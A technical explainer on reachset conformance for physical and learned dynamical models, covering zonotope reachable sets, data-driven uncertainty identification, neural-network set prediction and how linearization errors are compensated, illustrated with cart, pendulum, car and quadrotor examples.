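# Reachset conformance for learned dynamical models: reachable sets with coverage guarantees and their use in safety checks

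## What reachset conformance means and why safety checks need it

A model is reachset conformant to a dynamical system when, at every time step, the set of outputs that the model can produce contains every output that the system can produce. If no output in the model's set is dangerous, then no output of the system is dangerous either. An engineer can therefore prove safety on the model, where the computation is feasible, and rely on the proof for the real system, such as a car or a robot. The definition is the same whether the model consists of physical equations or a neural network trained on recordings.

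A dynamical system is anything whose condition changes over time according to rules, for example a vehicle, a robot arm or a brake circuit. Sensors and computers work at fixed intervals, so time here runs in steps k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a model has the form

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), \qquad y_k = g(x_k, u_k).$$

The state $x_k$ contains the quantities that, together with later inputs, determine the system's future (for a car, position, heading, speed and so on). The input $u_k$ consists of the controller's commands and any outside disturbances. The output $y_k$ is what the sensors measure. The *target system* is the real system, or a detailed simulator that stands in for it. The *nominal model* is the pair of deterministic functions $f$ and $g$, derived from physics or learned from data.

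### A good average fit does not bound the error

Classical system identification fits such models to recorded inputs and outputs by choosing f and g to make the average prediction error small. A model fitted this way describes the system well on average but does not bound how far the system can deviate from it (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026, *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*).

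For example, suppose a controller commands a cart on a track to move 1 m at every step, but the wheels slip, so the cart actually moves between 0.9 m and 1.1 m. With the position as both state and output, the target system is $x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k + w_k$, where the slip $w_k$ lies between −0.1 m and 0.1 m. If the slips in a large set of recordings average zero, a least-squares fit returns $x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k$, and adding any constant correction would increase the average squared error. Starting from 0, the model predicts that the cart will be at 9 m after nine commands, 0.5 m short of a wall at 9.5 m. But a cart that slips forward by 0.1 m at every step would hit the wall, because nine steps of 1.1 m would take it to 9.9 m.

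Looking at the spread of the errors as well as their average is of limited help. If the slips are uniformly distributed and independent from step to step, the final position has a standard deviation of about 17 cm, so the wall is nearly three standard deviations away and a few dozen test runs would probably pass without a collision. But a worn wheel can make the slip the same at every step, and then the errors add up instead of cancelling. More recordings from the same mix of carts would only make the estimate of the average slip more precise, and that estimate was already correct.

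In industry, this kind of mismatch is expensive mainly because it is found late. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) describes how it can hide unsafe behaviour until integration or acceptance testing, when a defect costs orders of magnitude more to correct than it would have earlier.

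### Reachable sets and the unsafe set

The alternative is to predict a set of outputs instead of a single one. A *test case*, indexed by m, consists of a planned initial state and a planned input sequence. Running it on the target system gives the measured outputs. Everything uncertain (the true initial state, the disturbances, the sensor noise and the model's own errors) can vary within bounded sets. The *reachable set* $\mathcal{Y}_k^{(m)}(S)$ contains all outputs that the system S can produce at step k of test case m under that uncertainty. For the cart, it is the stretch of track from 0.9k to 1.1k metres, or from 8.1 m to 9.9 m at step 9.

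The *unsafe set* $\mathcal{B}_k$ contains the outputs that the system must never reach at step k. It may change from step to step: for an automated car it can be the area of road that other vehicles might occupy at that moment. The safety check is then

$$\mathcal{Y}_k^{(m)}(S) \cap \mathcal{B}_k = \emptyset \quad \text{for every step } k.$$

For the cart, the unsafe set is every position from 9.5 m onwards. The reachable set ends at 8.8 m at step 8 and at 9.9 m at step 9, so it first overlaps the unsafe set at step 9. The safety check therefore correctly passes a plan of eight commands and fails a plan of nine.

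Exact reachable sets can be computed only for special classes of systems. In practice, algorithms compute an overapproximation, a larger set guaranteed to contain the exact one. A safety check that uses this larger set may raise a false alarm, because the set can overlap the unsafe set when the exact one does not, but the check cannot miss a real overlap.

### Zonotopes

Somebody has to store these sets in a computer and push them through the model step after step. The work on reachset conformance mostly uses *zonotopes* for this, convex sets that are symmetric about a center. A zonotope consists of a center c and a list of vectors $g_1, \dots, g_\eta$ called generators, which form the columns of a matrix G:

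$$\langle c, G \rangle = \Big\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^{\eta} \lambda_i g_i \;\Big|\; -1 \le \lambda_i \le 1 \,\Big\}.$$

In words: start at the center and move along each generator by any amount between its full length backwards and its full length forwards. Two operations on zonotopes are almost free. One is a linear map, which applies a matrix A to every point of the set. The other is the Minkowski sum, written ⊕, which adds every point of one set to every point of another:

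$$A\langle c, G\rangle = \langle Ac, AG\rangle, \qquad \langle c, G\rangle \oplus \langle d, H\rangle = \langle c + d, (G\;\, H)\rangle.$$

These are the operations that a linear model needs. If $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + w_k$, the states reachable at the next step are the current set mapped through $A$, plus the set of possible disturbances. Computing this set requires multiplying one matrix and appending some columns.

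A vehicle moves along a line, and its state is its position and velocity. Both are uncertain by ±1 around zero, so the initial set is a square with generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). Over one time unit, the velocity adds to the position. This map leaves (1, 0) unchanged and turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), so the square becomes a slanted parallelogram. A disturbance of ±1 on the velocity adds a third generator, (0, 1), and the resulting zonotope is a hexagon with corners at (2, 2), (2, 0), (0, −2), (−2, −2), (−2, 0) and (0, 2). The smallest upright box around it runs from −2 to 2 in both directions and has two corners that the hexagon leaves out. The box therefore includes states the vehicle cannot reach, such as being far ahead while moving fast backwards, which the zonotope excludes.

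A point z belongs to a zonotope exactly when there are multipliers $\lambda_i$ between −1 and 1 with $z = c + G\lambda$. These conditions are linear equations and inequalities, so we can later fit the uncertainty with a linear program. A zonotope is also an intersection of halfspaces, with one inequality per face, but Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, note that a zonotope with η generators in n dimensions can need up to $2\binom{\eta}{n-1}$ inequalities. For 20 generators in six dimensions, that is up to 31,008 inequalities, compared with 20 generator vectors. When the model is nonlinear, the usual approach is to linearize it and add a set that covers the resulting error.

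### The definition, and why safety transfers

Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues (2016), in *Reachset Conformance Testing of Hybrid Automata*, gave the relation its formal definition. In the discrete-time notation used here, a model $S_M$ is reachset-conformant to a target system $S_T$ if

$$\mathcal{Y}_k^{(m)}(S_T) \subseteq \mathcal{Y}_k^{(m)}(S_M) \quad \text{for every step } k \text{ and every possible test case } m.$$

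The proof that safety transfers takes two lines. Suppose the model passes the safety check, so that $\mathcal{Y}_k^{(m)}(S_M) \cap \mathcal{B}_k = \emptyset$. Then

$$\mathcal{Y}_k^{(m)}(S_T) \cap \mathcal{B}_k \;\subseteq\; \mathcal{Y}_k^{(m)}(S_M) \cap \mathcal{B}_k \;=\; \emptyset,$$

and the target system passes too.

*Reachset Conformance and Automatic Model Adaptation for Hybrid Systems* (Roehm, Rausch and Althoff, 2022) also shows the converse, that if every safety property of the model transfers to the target system, then the model is reachset conformant. If every safety property transfers, we can choose everything outside the model's reachable set as the unsafe set. The model never enters this set, so the target system doesn't either. All the target system's outputs therefore lie inside the model's reachable set, which is the definition of reachset conformance. No weaker relation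 transfers every safety property, though one can be enough for a particular unsafe set. For example, a model that underestimates how far a cart can lag behind still correctly predicts whether the cart can hit a wall ahead. But the unsafe set changes with every traffic situation, so relying on a weaker relation would mean justifying the model again each time.

The definition doesn't limit the size of the model's reachable sets. A model that can produce any output is conformant to every system, but it is useless for safety checks because its reachable set intersects every unsafe set. Suppose an engineer gives the cart model a slip of up to 0.5 m per step. The model is conformant, but it rejects a plan of seven commands because its reachable set extends to 10.5 m, although the real cart gets no further than 7.7 m. This excess is called conservatism. With a slip of up to 0.05 m, the model wrongly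 clears the plan of nine commands because its reachable set ends at 9.45 m. Roehm, Rausch and Althoff argue that the most useful model has just enough uncertainty to be conformant.

The check can therefore prove that the target system is safe, but not that it is unsafe. If the model's set overlaps the unsafe set, the system may still be safe, because the overlap may exist only because the model is conservative.

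Approximate algorithms can also undermine a safety proof that relies on conformance. Suppose an engineer cannot compute the model's exact reachable set and establishes conformance using an overapproximation. Some real output may lie inside the overapproximation but outside the exact set. If a later safety check uses a tighter algorithm, the computed set can exclude that output, and the proof then no longer covers it. Lützow and Althoff therefore require the safety check to use the same algorithm that was used to establish conformance, or a more overapproximative one.

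### What measurements can refute and cannot prove

The definition quantifies over every possible test case and over every output that the target system could produce. For a physical system nobody has either list. What an engineer has is a finite collection $\mathcal{M}$ of test cases and one measured output per time step in each. *Data-driven reachset conformance* asks only for what these can show:

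$$y_k^{(m)}(S_T) \in \mathcal{Y}_k^{(m)}(S_M) \quad \text{for every step } k \text{ and every test case } m \in \mathcal{M}.$$

A model is not conformant if even one measurement falls outside its reachable set. Roehm and colleagues made this test sound in 2016 by comparing measurements, which give a subset of what the target system can do, with a computed superset of what the model can do. A measured point outside that superset is also outside the model's exact reachable set, so the system's reachable set is not contained in the model's. If sensor error can put the true output up to ε away from the reading, the whole ball of radius ε around the reading must lie outside the computed set. Otherwise, the true output might be inside it and the counterexample could be spurious.

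Passing the test proves much less, because untested plans may produce outputs that the model cannot, and so may a repeat of a tested plan, since the disturbances will differ. Suppose no slip in the cart's recorded runs exceeds 0.05 m. A model with that bound encloses every measurement and so satisfies the data-driven definition. Yet the safety check used this same model when it approved the nine-command plan, which sends the worn cart into the wall. *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process* (Rausch and Oehlerking, 2018) states that further tests without a counterexample raise confidence that the model is conformant but never amount to a formal proof, unless one adds assumptions about how the system behaves. Statistical assumptions give a bound on the probability that a new test case falls outside the reachable sets.

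Measurement noise weakens the claim a little further because, as Lützow and colleagues note, every guarantee then refers to the measured quantities and not to the true states and outputs. For example, a set that encloses all GPS readings of a car may not enclose the car's true positions. Enclosing those also requires a bound on the GPS error.

### Traces, states and the pendulum

Reachable sets describe each time step separately. They carry no information about which output at one step goes with which output at the next, and Lützow and colleagues use a pendulum to show what this leaves out. The angle θ and the angular velocity ω of their model follow

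$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \Delta t\,\omega_k + w_k, \qquad \omega_{k+1} = \omega_k + \Delta t\Big(-\frac{g}{l}\sin\theta_k + \tau_k\Big),$$

where $\tau_k$ is the normalized torque, g the gravitational acceleration, l the length of the pendulum and Δt the step size; the output is the angle. Let the pendulum hang at rest with no torque, and let the only uncertainty be a single kick $w_0$ to the angle at step 0, equal to either a or −a. The angle at step 1 is then $w_0$. The velocity at step 1 is still zero, because gravity had nothing to pull on while the angle was zero, so the angle at step 2 equals the angle at step 1.

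The reachable sets at steps 1 and 2 therefore both consist of the values a and −a. Picking one value from each set gives four sequences, but the pendulum can produce only two of them. The sequence "first a, then −a" is impossible because the kick would have to be both a and −a, even though each output is reachable at its own step.

Suppose a target system does jump from a to −a, and the pendulum is its model. The sets of possible outputs agree at each step, so reachset conformance holds. But the statement "the angle at step 2 equals the angle at step 1" is true of the model and false of the target system, so proving it for the model does not prove it for the target system. Roehm and colleagues gave a similar example in 2016. Their model has only constant outputs, each between −1 and 1, and the target system produces sine waves of amplitude 0.5. The sine waves never leave the model's reachable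 set, so the model is reachset-conformant even though it cannot produce any of them.

*Trace conformance* closes this gap by requiring every trace of the target system, meaning a whole output sequence, to be a trace of the model. It differs from reachset conformance only in the order of two quantifiers. Reachset conformance requires that, for each target trace and each time, some model trace agrees at that time, possibly a different one each time, whereas trace conformance requires one model trace to agree at all times. The two coincide for a deterministic model, which has only one trace per test case.

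*Simulation conformance* also covers the internal state. In Lützow and colleagues' version, the model must reproduce the target system's sequence of states and outputs jointly, under a single choice of the uncertain quantities. This is stricter than matching the states and outputs separately, which could use different disturbances for each. It also requires measurements of the full state, which are available when the target system is a high-fidelity simulator but often not otherwise.

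Each relation implies the weaker ones, and the stricter relations allow more kinds of statement to move from model to target system.

| Relation | What the model must reproduce | Measurements needed | What transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | Each output at its own time step | Outputs | Safety properties of outputs; reachset temporal logic |
| Trace conformance | Whole output sequences | Outputs | The above, and linear temporal logic over outputs |
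| Simulation conformance | Whole sequences of states and outputs together | States and outputs | The above, and properties of the states |

Linear temporal logic is a formal language for statements about the order of events and whether they eventually happen, such as "whenever the brake is pressed, the speed eventually drops to zero". Reachset temporal logic is a more limited language for statements about reachable sets over time.

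Proving that a car avoids collision does not require trace conformance. The car collides if its position lies in the unsafe set at some step, so each step can be checked separately. Spurious output sequences in the model do not invalidate such a proof, because every output in them is already in the reachable set. A trace-conformant model also generally needs a richer structure or more uncertainty, and Roehm and colleagues observed that testing trace conformance means sampling the model's nondeterminism as well as its inputs. Rausch and Oehlerking, whose report includes an earlier text of the survey *Model conformance for cyber-physical systems* (2019), therefore recommend reachset conformance for safety properties without a temporal part.

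The recommendation does not cover rules that depend on which outputs follow one another, such as "the brake temperature may exceed 400 degrees for at most two consecutive steps". Reachset conformance does not, in general, transfer such rules from the model to the real system, though it does transfer the simpler rule that the temperature never exceeds 400 degrees.

### From testing conformance to establishing it

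Reachset conformance grew out of a shortage of computing time. In *Reachability Computation of Low-Order Models*, Althoff and Dolan (2012) wanted an automated car to verify its planned manoeuvres while driving, by checking that the area it might occupy never overlaps the area that other road users might occupy. Doing this quickly enough calls for a small model, so they used a "bicycle model" with six state variables, which lumps each pair of wheels into one. They compared it with a far more detailed model with 28 state variables, including the roll and pitch of the body and the spin of each wheel. To make up for the simplification, they enlarged the small model's set of initial states and added disturbances, so that its reachable set would enclose what the detailed model does. They called this property behavior inclusion.

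They could not prove that the small model's reachable set contained the detailed model's, because the algorithms of the time could not compute the reachable set of the 28-variable detailed model. Instead, they searched for counterexamples. They used the rapidly-exploring random tree, a search method from robot motion planning, to steer simulations of the detailed model towards states not yet visited during an evasive manoeuvre, a moose test (a sudden swerve around an obstacle) and cornering. If intensive offline testing found no state outside the small model's reachable set, they assumed that inclusion held.

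Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues turned this into a formal relation four years later and made the test stricter. Althoff and Dolan had checked points against the axis-aligned box around each zonotope, so a point in a corner of the box could pass even if it lay outside the zonotope. Roehm and colleagues replaced the box with a many-sided polytope and found violations that the box check had missed. For the same pair of vehicle models, they then varied the small model's bounds on slip-angle error and acceleration error, and mapped which combinations a counterexample could refute.

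The natural next step after such a map is to search for the smallest bounds that the data do not refute. Roehm, Rausch and Althoff automated this search in 2022 with Bayesian optimization, which chooses each new trial using a statistical fit to the earlier ones, and applied it to driving data from a real automated vehicle. Others were already working on the same problem, and Lützow and Althoff list methods that enlarge the uncertainty step by step until the reachable sets contain every measurement, and methods that compute intervals around all observed prediction errors. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the later development from convex programs that minimize the size of the uncertainty sets to linear programs that minimize the size of the reachable sets. In all of these methods, the engineer adds uncertainty to the model until every measurement is reachable. The model therefore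 passes the data-driven test on those recordings by construction, and only new recordings can refute it.

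## Turning a learned model into one that predicts sets

To make a model's reachable sets enclose every measurement, an engineer first chooses a nominal model (the functions f and g that predict a single trajectory) and where to add uncertainty to it. These choices determine how large the sets must be, and a bad choice can make enclosing the data impossible.

### Known, partly known and learned dynamics

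In *white-box identification*, the engineer knows f and g and has to find only the uncertainty. In *gray-box identification*, the engineer knows the equations but not some of their constants, such as a car's wheelbase. *Black-box identification* learns the equations themselves from recordings. Lützow and Althoff treat all three as the same optimization problem with different unknowns. The problem is to make the reachable sets as small as possible while still containing every measurement. Training a neural network is black-box identification, but once its weights are fixed, finding its uncertainty is a white-box problem.

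The white-box problem is easy to solve with a linear program. Adding unknown constants makes the problem nonlinear, and finding the global optimum of a general nonlinear problem is computationally intractable, so Lützow and Althoff look for a good local optimum. The obvious method nests two optimizations. A solver picks constants, the linear program computes how large the sets would have to be with them, and the process repeats. This is slow because each new choice of constants requires solving a linear program. Lützow and Althoff instead fit the constants first and solve the linear program once at the end. The first stage minimizes the sum, over all time steps and test cases, of the largest deviation between measurement and prediction. That sum can never exceed the final size of the sets, since a symmetric set around the prediction must reach at least as far as the farthest measurement.

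Minimizing the largest error can give a different model from minimizing the average squared error. Suppose a model's errors run from −2 cm to 10 cm and average zero. Least squares leaves the prediction where it is, so a symmetric set around it needs a half-width of 10 cm. Shifting the prediction by 4 cm raises the average squared error but cuts the half-width to 6 cm. A neural network trained on squared error and used as the nominal model can also require a wider set than necessary.

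For the black-box case, Lützow and Althoff use models that predict the next output from the last few outputs and inputs, so nobody has to define or estimate an internal state. They find the prediction formula by genetic programming, in which a computer generates random formulas from building blocks such as addition, multiplication and cosine, keeps those that fit best, recombines and mutates them, and repeats. They note that neural networks could replace genetic programming, and Lützow, Urbano and colleagues use a neural network in their model of a brake system.

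A formula can fit every recording well and still have an enormous reachable set. This can happen when it divides by a term that comes close to zero for a rare input sequence. The training data will probably miss that sequence, but a set of inputs is much more likely to include it. Lützow and Althoff therefore evolved 300 formulas for 95 generations to reduce squared error, kept the best 100, and evolved those for five more generations to reduce the size of the reachable sets that each formula would need.

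The comparison used four simulated systems whose true equations and uncertainty sets were known. Two were versions of a linear pedestrian model, one with an internal state and one without. The others were the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with three variables, two of them measured, and a nonlinear input-output benchmark. Each system had 100 data sets of 20 test cases, and every test case was run ten times with different disturbances. The black-box methods were tested only on the two nonlinear systems and had 1,600 additional test cases to learn from.

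| Method | Size of reachable sets (true model = 1) | Failures | Time per data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 1.00 | 0% | 0.09 s |
| White-box, additive uncertainty only | 1.88 | 0% | 0.10 s |
| Gray-box, constants first, largest error | 1.02 | 4% | 12.6 s |
| Gray-box, constants first, squared error | 1.16 | 0.25% | 5.0 s |
| Gray-box, nested | 1.49 | 11.5% | 20.7 s |
| Black-box, squared error then set size | 6.53 | 0.12% | 220 s |
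| Black-box, squared error only | 12.68 | 29.6% | 181 s |

A run counts as a failure if the method found no conformant model, or one whose sets were more than 100 times too large. The sizes are averages over the successful runs, which makes the method in the last row look better than it is, since it failed almost a third of the time. The black-box rows also lack the two easy linear systems, so the jump from 1.02 to 6.53 somewhat overstates how much larger the sets become when the equations have to be learned. Comparing the two black-box rows with each other is fairer. Most of the difference between them comes from the Lorenz system; on the input-output benchmark the two methods produced sets of similar size.

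Even the models with sets six times too large enclose their identification data. The price of a poor nominal model is conservatism.

### Where the uncertainty enters

With every possible source of uncertainty included, the model reads

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k) + e_{x,k}, \qquad y_k = g(x_k, u_k) + e_{y,k}.$$

The initial state can deviate from its planned value $\bar{x}_0$, and each input from its planned value $\bar{u}_k$. The input vector also contains disturbances and sensor noise, whose planned value is usually zero. The additive terms $e_{x,k}$ and $e_{y,k}$ stand for errors in the equations themselves. The deviations of the initial state and of the inputs come from the zonotopes

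$$\mathcal{X}_{\Delta,0} = \langle 0,\, G_x\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha_x)\rangle, \qquad \mathcal{U}_{\Delta,k} = \langle 0,\, G_u\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha_u)\rangle.$$

The columns of the *generator templates*, the matrices $G_x$ and $G_u$, are directions that the engineer fixes in advance. The *scaling factors* α are the lengths along those directions, and the identification computes them from data. For the pendulum from the previous section, with sensor noise added to the measured angle, the simplest template gives every uncertain quantity its own direction, so there are five scaling factors, one each for the initial angle, the initial velocity, the torque, the kick to the angle, and the noise.

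A template can also link several quantities. In their model of an industrial robot with six joints, Lützow and colleagues gave twelve disturbances a single shared generator, whose components they took from the spread of the states on two reserved recordings, so one factor scales all twelve. This keeps the number of unknowns small, and the coverage guarantee weakens as that number grows. However, the disturbances can then vary only in fixed proportion to one another.

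The second row of the table gives the results when only additive errors are allowed, as in earlier methods. Under that restriction, the sets were on average 1.88 times as large as necessary. The excess came from two of the four systems. In the Lorenz system, for example, the true uncertainty is instead in a coefficient that multiplies the difference between two state variables, so its effect grows with that difference and vanishes when the two are equal. An additive error of fixed size must be large enough for the worst moment, so it is too large at every other moment. The additive sets also sometimes missed measurements in new test cases. For the pedestrian model with an internal state and for the input-output benchmark, additive errors had much the same effect as the true uncertainty, so the restriction barely enlarged the sets.

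### A real car

Lützow and Althoff also identified a model of EDGAR, an automated research vehicle. The nominal model has five state variables (two position coordinates, steering angle, speed and heading), and the car measures position, steering-wheel angle and speed. Uncertainty could enter through all five initial values, two control inputs, five disturbances and four noise terms, so there were 16 scaling factors to find.

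Using 84 recorded test cases of six time steps each, the linear program set seven of the 16 factors to zero (to two decimals), including those for both control inputs. The noise bounds on the two position readings were the largest, at 2.82 and 1.84. If these are in metres, they alone make the predicted set at least 3.7 m wide in its narrower direction, about the width of a motorway lane. The program therefore attributed most of the mismatch in the recordings to sensor noise, while disturbances of the motion itself were at most 0.06.

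On 304 new test cases of ten steps each, the white-box model's reachable sets contained 98.9% of the measurements. The gray-box model, for which the wheelbase and two other constants also had to be estimated, contained 93.6%, plausibly because it had more freedom to adapt to the 84 recordings. Enlarging all the uncertainty sets by a factor of 1.2 raised the figures to 99.2% and 97.6%, but containing every measurement required a factor of 3, which Lützow and Althoff attribute to outliers in the recordings.

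These percentages are of individual measurements, whereas a safety proof requires the whole test case to stay inside the sets. The 304 test cases contain 3,040 time steps, so 1.1% is about 33 measurements outside. If each of those came from a different test case, 11% of the test cases would have left the sets. The new test cases were also longer than the ones used for identification, so their last four steps tested the model beyond the horizon it was fitted on.

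### Uncertainty inside a neural network

An engineer can name the parts of a car model that might be inaccurate, but none of the thousands of weights in a neural network is an obvious place to add uncertainty. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* describes how to do this for regression (predicting numbers) and classification (predicting a category).

The procedure starts from a finished predictor f(x), which nobody retrains. Its second step inserts uncertain variables u into the predictor, giving an augmented function $\tilde{f}(x,u)$ that equals f(x) when u is zero. Last, a linear program finds the zonotope $\mathcal{U}$ from which u may come, so that the prediction sets

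$$\mathcal{Y}(x) = \{\, f(x) + \bar{D}(x)\,u \;\mid\; u \in \mathcal{U} \,\}, \qquad \bar{D}(x) = \frac{\partial \tilde{f}(x,u)}{\partial u}\Big|_{u=0},$$

contain the observed outputs and are as small as possible. The matrix $\bar{D}(x)$ states how strongly each uncertain variable moves each output, to first order.

The simplest place for u is the output. This gives a set of the same size and shape for every input. Uncertainty in the network's parameters gives sets that adapt, and the biases are a convenient choice. A bias is the constant that a neuron adds to its weighted inputs before applying its activation function. Take a network with a single hidden neuron and two outputs, tanh(x) and 2 tanh(x), and add an uncertain u to the neuron's bias. The outputs become tanh(x + u) and 2 tanh(x + u), and their derivatives with respect to u are

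$$\bar{D}(x) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 - \tanh^2 x \\ 2\,(1 - \tanh^2 x) \end{pmatrix}.$$

At x = 0 this is the vector (1, 2), and at x = 2 it is about (0.07, 0.14). The uncertain bias therefore has a much larger effect at x = 0, where the neuron is sensitive, than at x = 2, where it has saturated. It also moves both outputs together. If the bias may vary by ±0.3 and each output by another ±0.1, the prediction set at x = 0 is a slanted hexagon with an area of 0.4. The smallest upright box around it has an area of 1.12, because it also includes points where one output is far too high and the other far too low.

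Nobody knows the best places to put uncertain variables in a large network. Too many of them increase computing time and reduce coverage through overfitting, while badly placed ones make the sets large or leave some observation impossible to enclose. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* recommends making every output uncertain and picking the remaining variables at random from the parameters. In its experiments, this did better than purely random selection and better than a more elaborate choice based on a matrix factorization. Making every output uncertain ensures that the set can always be enlarged. Uncertain biases alone don't ensure this, because many networks use the activation function ReLU, which passes positive values on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron whose input is negative has a derivative of zero, so a small change in its bias has no effect on the prediction. If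 all the chosen biases belonged to such neurons for some input, no scaling factor could enlarge the set there.

In classification, the network returns a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Different classes can score highest at different points in a zonotope of scores, so the prediction is a set of classes. The linear program requires the zonotope to contain at least one point where the correct class scores highest or ties for highest. Suppose the object is a truck, and the scores are 2.0 for "car", 1.7 for "truck" and 0.5 for "bicycle". If every score can vary by ±0.15, car and truck can tie at 1.85, while bicycle cannot exceed 0.65. The predicted set is then {car, truck}, which includes the correct class and excludes bicycle.

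The experiments compared zono-conformal prediction with interval predictor models, which fit an interval around a one-dimensional prediction, and with standard conformal prediction, which sizes its sets from a predictor's errors on separate calibration data. The zono-conformal sets were smaller, with similar coverage on test data.

In this method, the linearized network is the set predictor. The zonotope $\mathcal{Y}(x)$ is not guaranteed to contain everything that $\tilde{f}(x,u)$ could return, and it doesn't need to, because the linear program fits it directly to the observed outputs. The lack of a guarantee is more of a problem for a dynamical model, because errors pass from one step to the next and an engineer may want to run the original nonlinear model in a later safety check.

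### How uncertainty spreads over time

The computation begins with the *reference trajectory*, the single prediction that the nominal model makes when everything goes to plan:

$$\bar{x}_{k+1} = f(\bar{x}_k, \bar{u}_k), \qquad \bar{y}_k = g(\bar{x}_k, \bar{u}_k).$$

At each point of this trajectory one computes four matrices of derivatives, called Jacobians. $A_k$ and $B_k$ contain the derivatives of f with respect to the state and the input, and $C_k$ and $D_k$ those of g. For a neural network, the automatic differentiation used in training supplies them. Writing Δ for a deviation from the reference, small deviations follow

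$$\Delta x_{k+1} \approx A_k\,\Delta x_k + B_k\,\Delta u_k, \qquad \Delta y_k \approx C_k\,\Delta x_k + D_k\,\Delta u_k.$$

Inserting the first equation into itself repeatedly, back to step 0, expresses the output deviation through the original uncertainties alone:

$$\Delta y_k \approx \bar{C}_k\,\Delta x_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{k} \bar{D}_{k,i}\,\Delta u_i,$$

$$\bar{C}_k = C_k A_{k-1}\cdots A_0, \qquad \bar{D}_{k,i} = C_k A_{k-1}\cdots A_{i+1} B_i \;\;(i<k), \qquad \bar{D}_{k,k} = D_k.$$

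These are the *propagation matrices*. $\bar{D}_{k,i}$ carries a deviation that enters at step i forward to the output at step k. Replacing each deviation by the set it comes from, and each sum by a Minkowski sum, gives the reachable set of the linearized model:

$$\bar{\mathcal{Y}}_k = \bar{y}_k \oplus \bar{C}_k\,\mathcal{X}_{\Delta,0} \oplus \bigoplus_{i=0}^{k} \bar{D}_{k,i}\,\mathcal{U}_{\Delta,i}.$$

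Every operation is a linear map or a Minkowski sum, so the result is again a zonotope. The scaling factors enter its generators linearly. The formula is exact for the linearized model because each uncertain quantity appears only once. For the cart from the previous section, all the relevant matrices equal 1. The set at step 9 is therefore 9 m plus nine slips of up to 0.1 m in either direction, which gives the same range as before, 8.1 m to 9.9 m.

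The pendulum shows how the sources differ. Let it hang at rest, with a length of 1 m and a step size of 0.05 s. The half-width of the predicted angle at step 2 is then

$$0.975\,\alpha_\theta + 0.1\,\alpha_\omega + 0.0025\,\alpha_\tau + 2\,\alpha_w + \alpha_v,$$

with one factor each for the initial angle, the initial velocity, the torque, the kick and the noise. Two kicks have had time to act by then, so their bound counts twice. Sensor noise counts once however long the prediction runs, because the noise in one reading does not affect the next. Lützow and colleagues simulated a pendulum with a known initial state, torque errors up to 0.1 rad/s², kicks up to 0.0002 rad and noise up to 0.005 rad. With those bounds the half-width at step 2 is 0.00565 rad, almost all of it noise.

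### When the linearization breaks conformance

The linearized set can contain points that the nonlinear model cannot reach. Suppose a pendulum model has a 1 m rod and outputs the horizontal position of the bob, sin θ, and that only the angle θ is uncertain. We linearize about the pendulum hanging straight down, where sin θ ≈ θ, so the linearized model predicts a position equal to the angle. The real pendulum has a longer rod than the model, and we measure its bob at a horizontal position of 0.95 m.

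The smallest uncertainty that puts 0.95 m into the linearized set is an angle of ±0.95 rad. The sine of 0.95 is only 0.81, so the nonlinear model with this uncertainty reaches at most 0.81 m. It is therefore not conformant to the measurement from which the engineer identified it. If a wall stood at 0.9 m, an exact computation with the nonlinear model would find no collision.

In *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, Lützow and Althoff avoid this outcome by adding a set that encloses all linearization errors to the linearized set whenever they compute a reachable set. The resulting set contains the linearized set and therefore the measurements. This works only if, as their rule requires, the safety check doesn't use a tighter algorithm than the identification did.

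ConfID, the framework that Lützow and colleagues published in 2026, removes this dependence on the algorithm by changing the model. Let $\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{x,k}$ and $\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{y,k}$ be sets that enclose every linearization error of f and g at step k. Theorem 1 of their paper requires that the additive model errors may take the negative of each such value:

$$e_{x,k} \in \mathcal{E}_{x,k} \supseteq -\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{x,k}, \qquad e_{y,k} \in \mathcal{E}_{y,k} \supseteq -\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{y,k} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \bar{\mathcal{Y}}_k \subseteq \mathcal{Y}_k(S_M).$$

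The nonlinear model can then reach everything that the linearized model can. For any point in the linearized set, some initial deviation and some sequence of input deviations take the linearized model there. With the same deviations, the nonlinear model departs from the linearized model at each step by some linearization error ℓ. The additive term can take the value −ℓ, which cancels this error, so the nonlinear model follows the linearized one to the same point. Since the linear program places all measurements inside the linearized sets, the nonlinear model can reach every measurement.

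In the pendulum example, the true linearization error is at most 0.137 m for angles up to 0.95 rad. An additive term of ±0.137 m extends the nonlinear model's reach from 0.813 m to exactly 0.95 m. In general nobody can compute the exact range of the error, so ConfID bounds it with the second-order remainder of a Taylor expansion, which is half the largest second derivative times the squared deviation. Here that gives a bound of 0.367 m and a compensated reach of 1.18 m. Expanding one order further gives a bound of 0.143 m and a reach of 0.956 m but requires a third derivative.

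Lützow and colleagues also point out that a standard reachability algorithm adds its own bound on the linearization error, even though the additive terms are there to cancel that error. For the pendulum with the second-order bound, it would return ±(0.95 + 0.367 + 0.367), or about ±1.68 m, although the farthest measurement was at 0.95 m.

### Testing the compensation on a quadrotor

Lützow and colleagues used a simulated quadrotor flying in a vertical plane to test whether the compensation matters in practice. The model is nonlinear because the thrust depends on the square of the rotor commands and its direction on the sine and cosine of the pitch angle. The target system was 5% heavier than the model and had a 5% larger moment of inertia. To make the linearization error grow, they multiplied the target system's command errors, disturbances and noise by factors from 0.25 to 4. For each factor,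 they identified models 20 times, each time from 100 test cases of ten steps. The versions with and without compensation used the same scaling factors, because the linear program does not involve the additive terms. To decide whether a model could reproduce a test case, they used an optimizer to search for deviations that matched the measurements to within one millionth of a unit. An optimizer can miss a solution, so the reported coverage is a lower bound.

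| Quadrotor model | With compensation | Without compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Reachset and trace conformance, identification data | 100% | about 95% |
| Reachset and trace conformance, new test cases | about 95% | about 93% |
| Simulation conformance | 100% of identification data, about 96% of new test cases | from about 90% (smallest errors) down to 70% (largest) |

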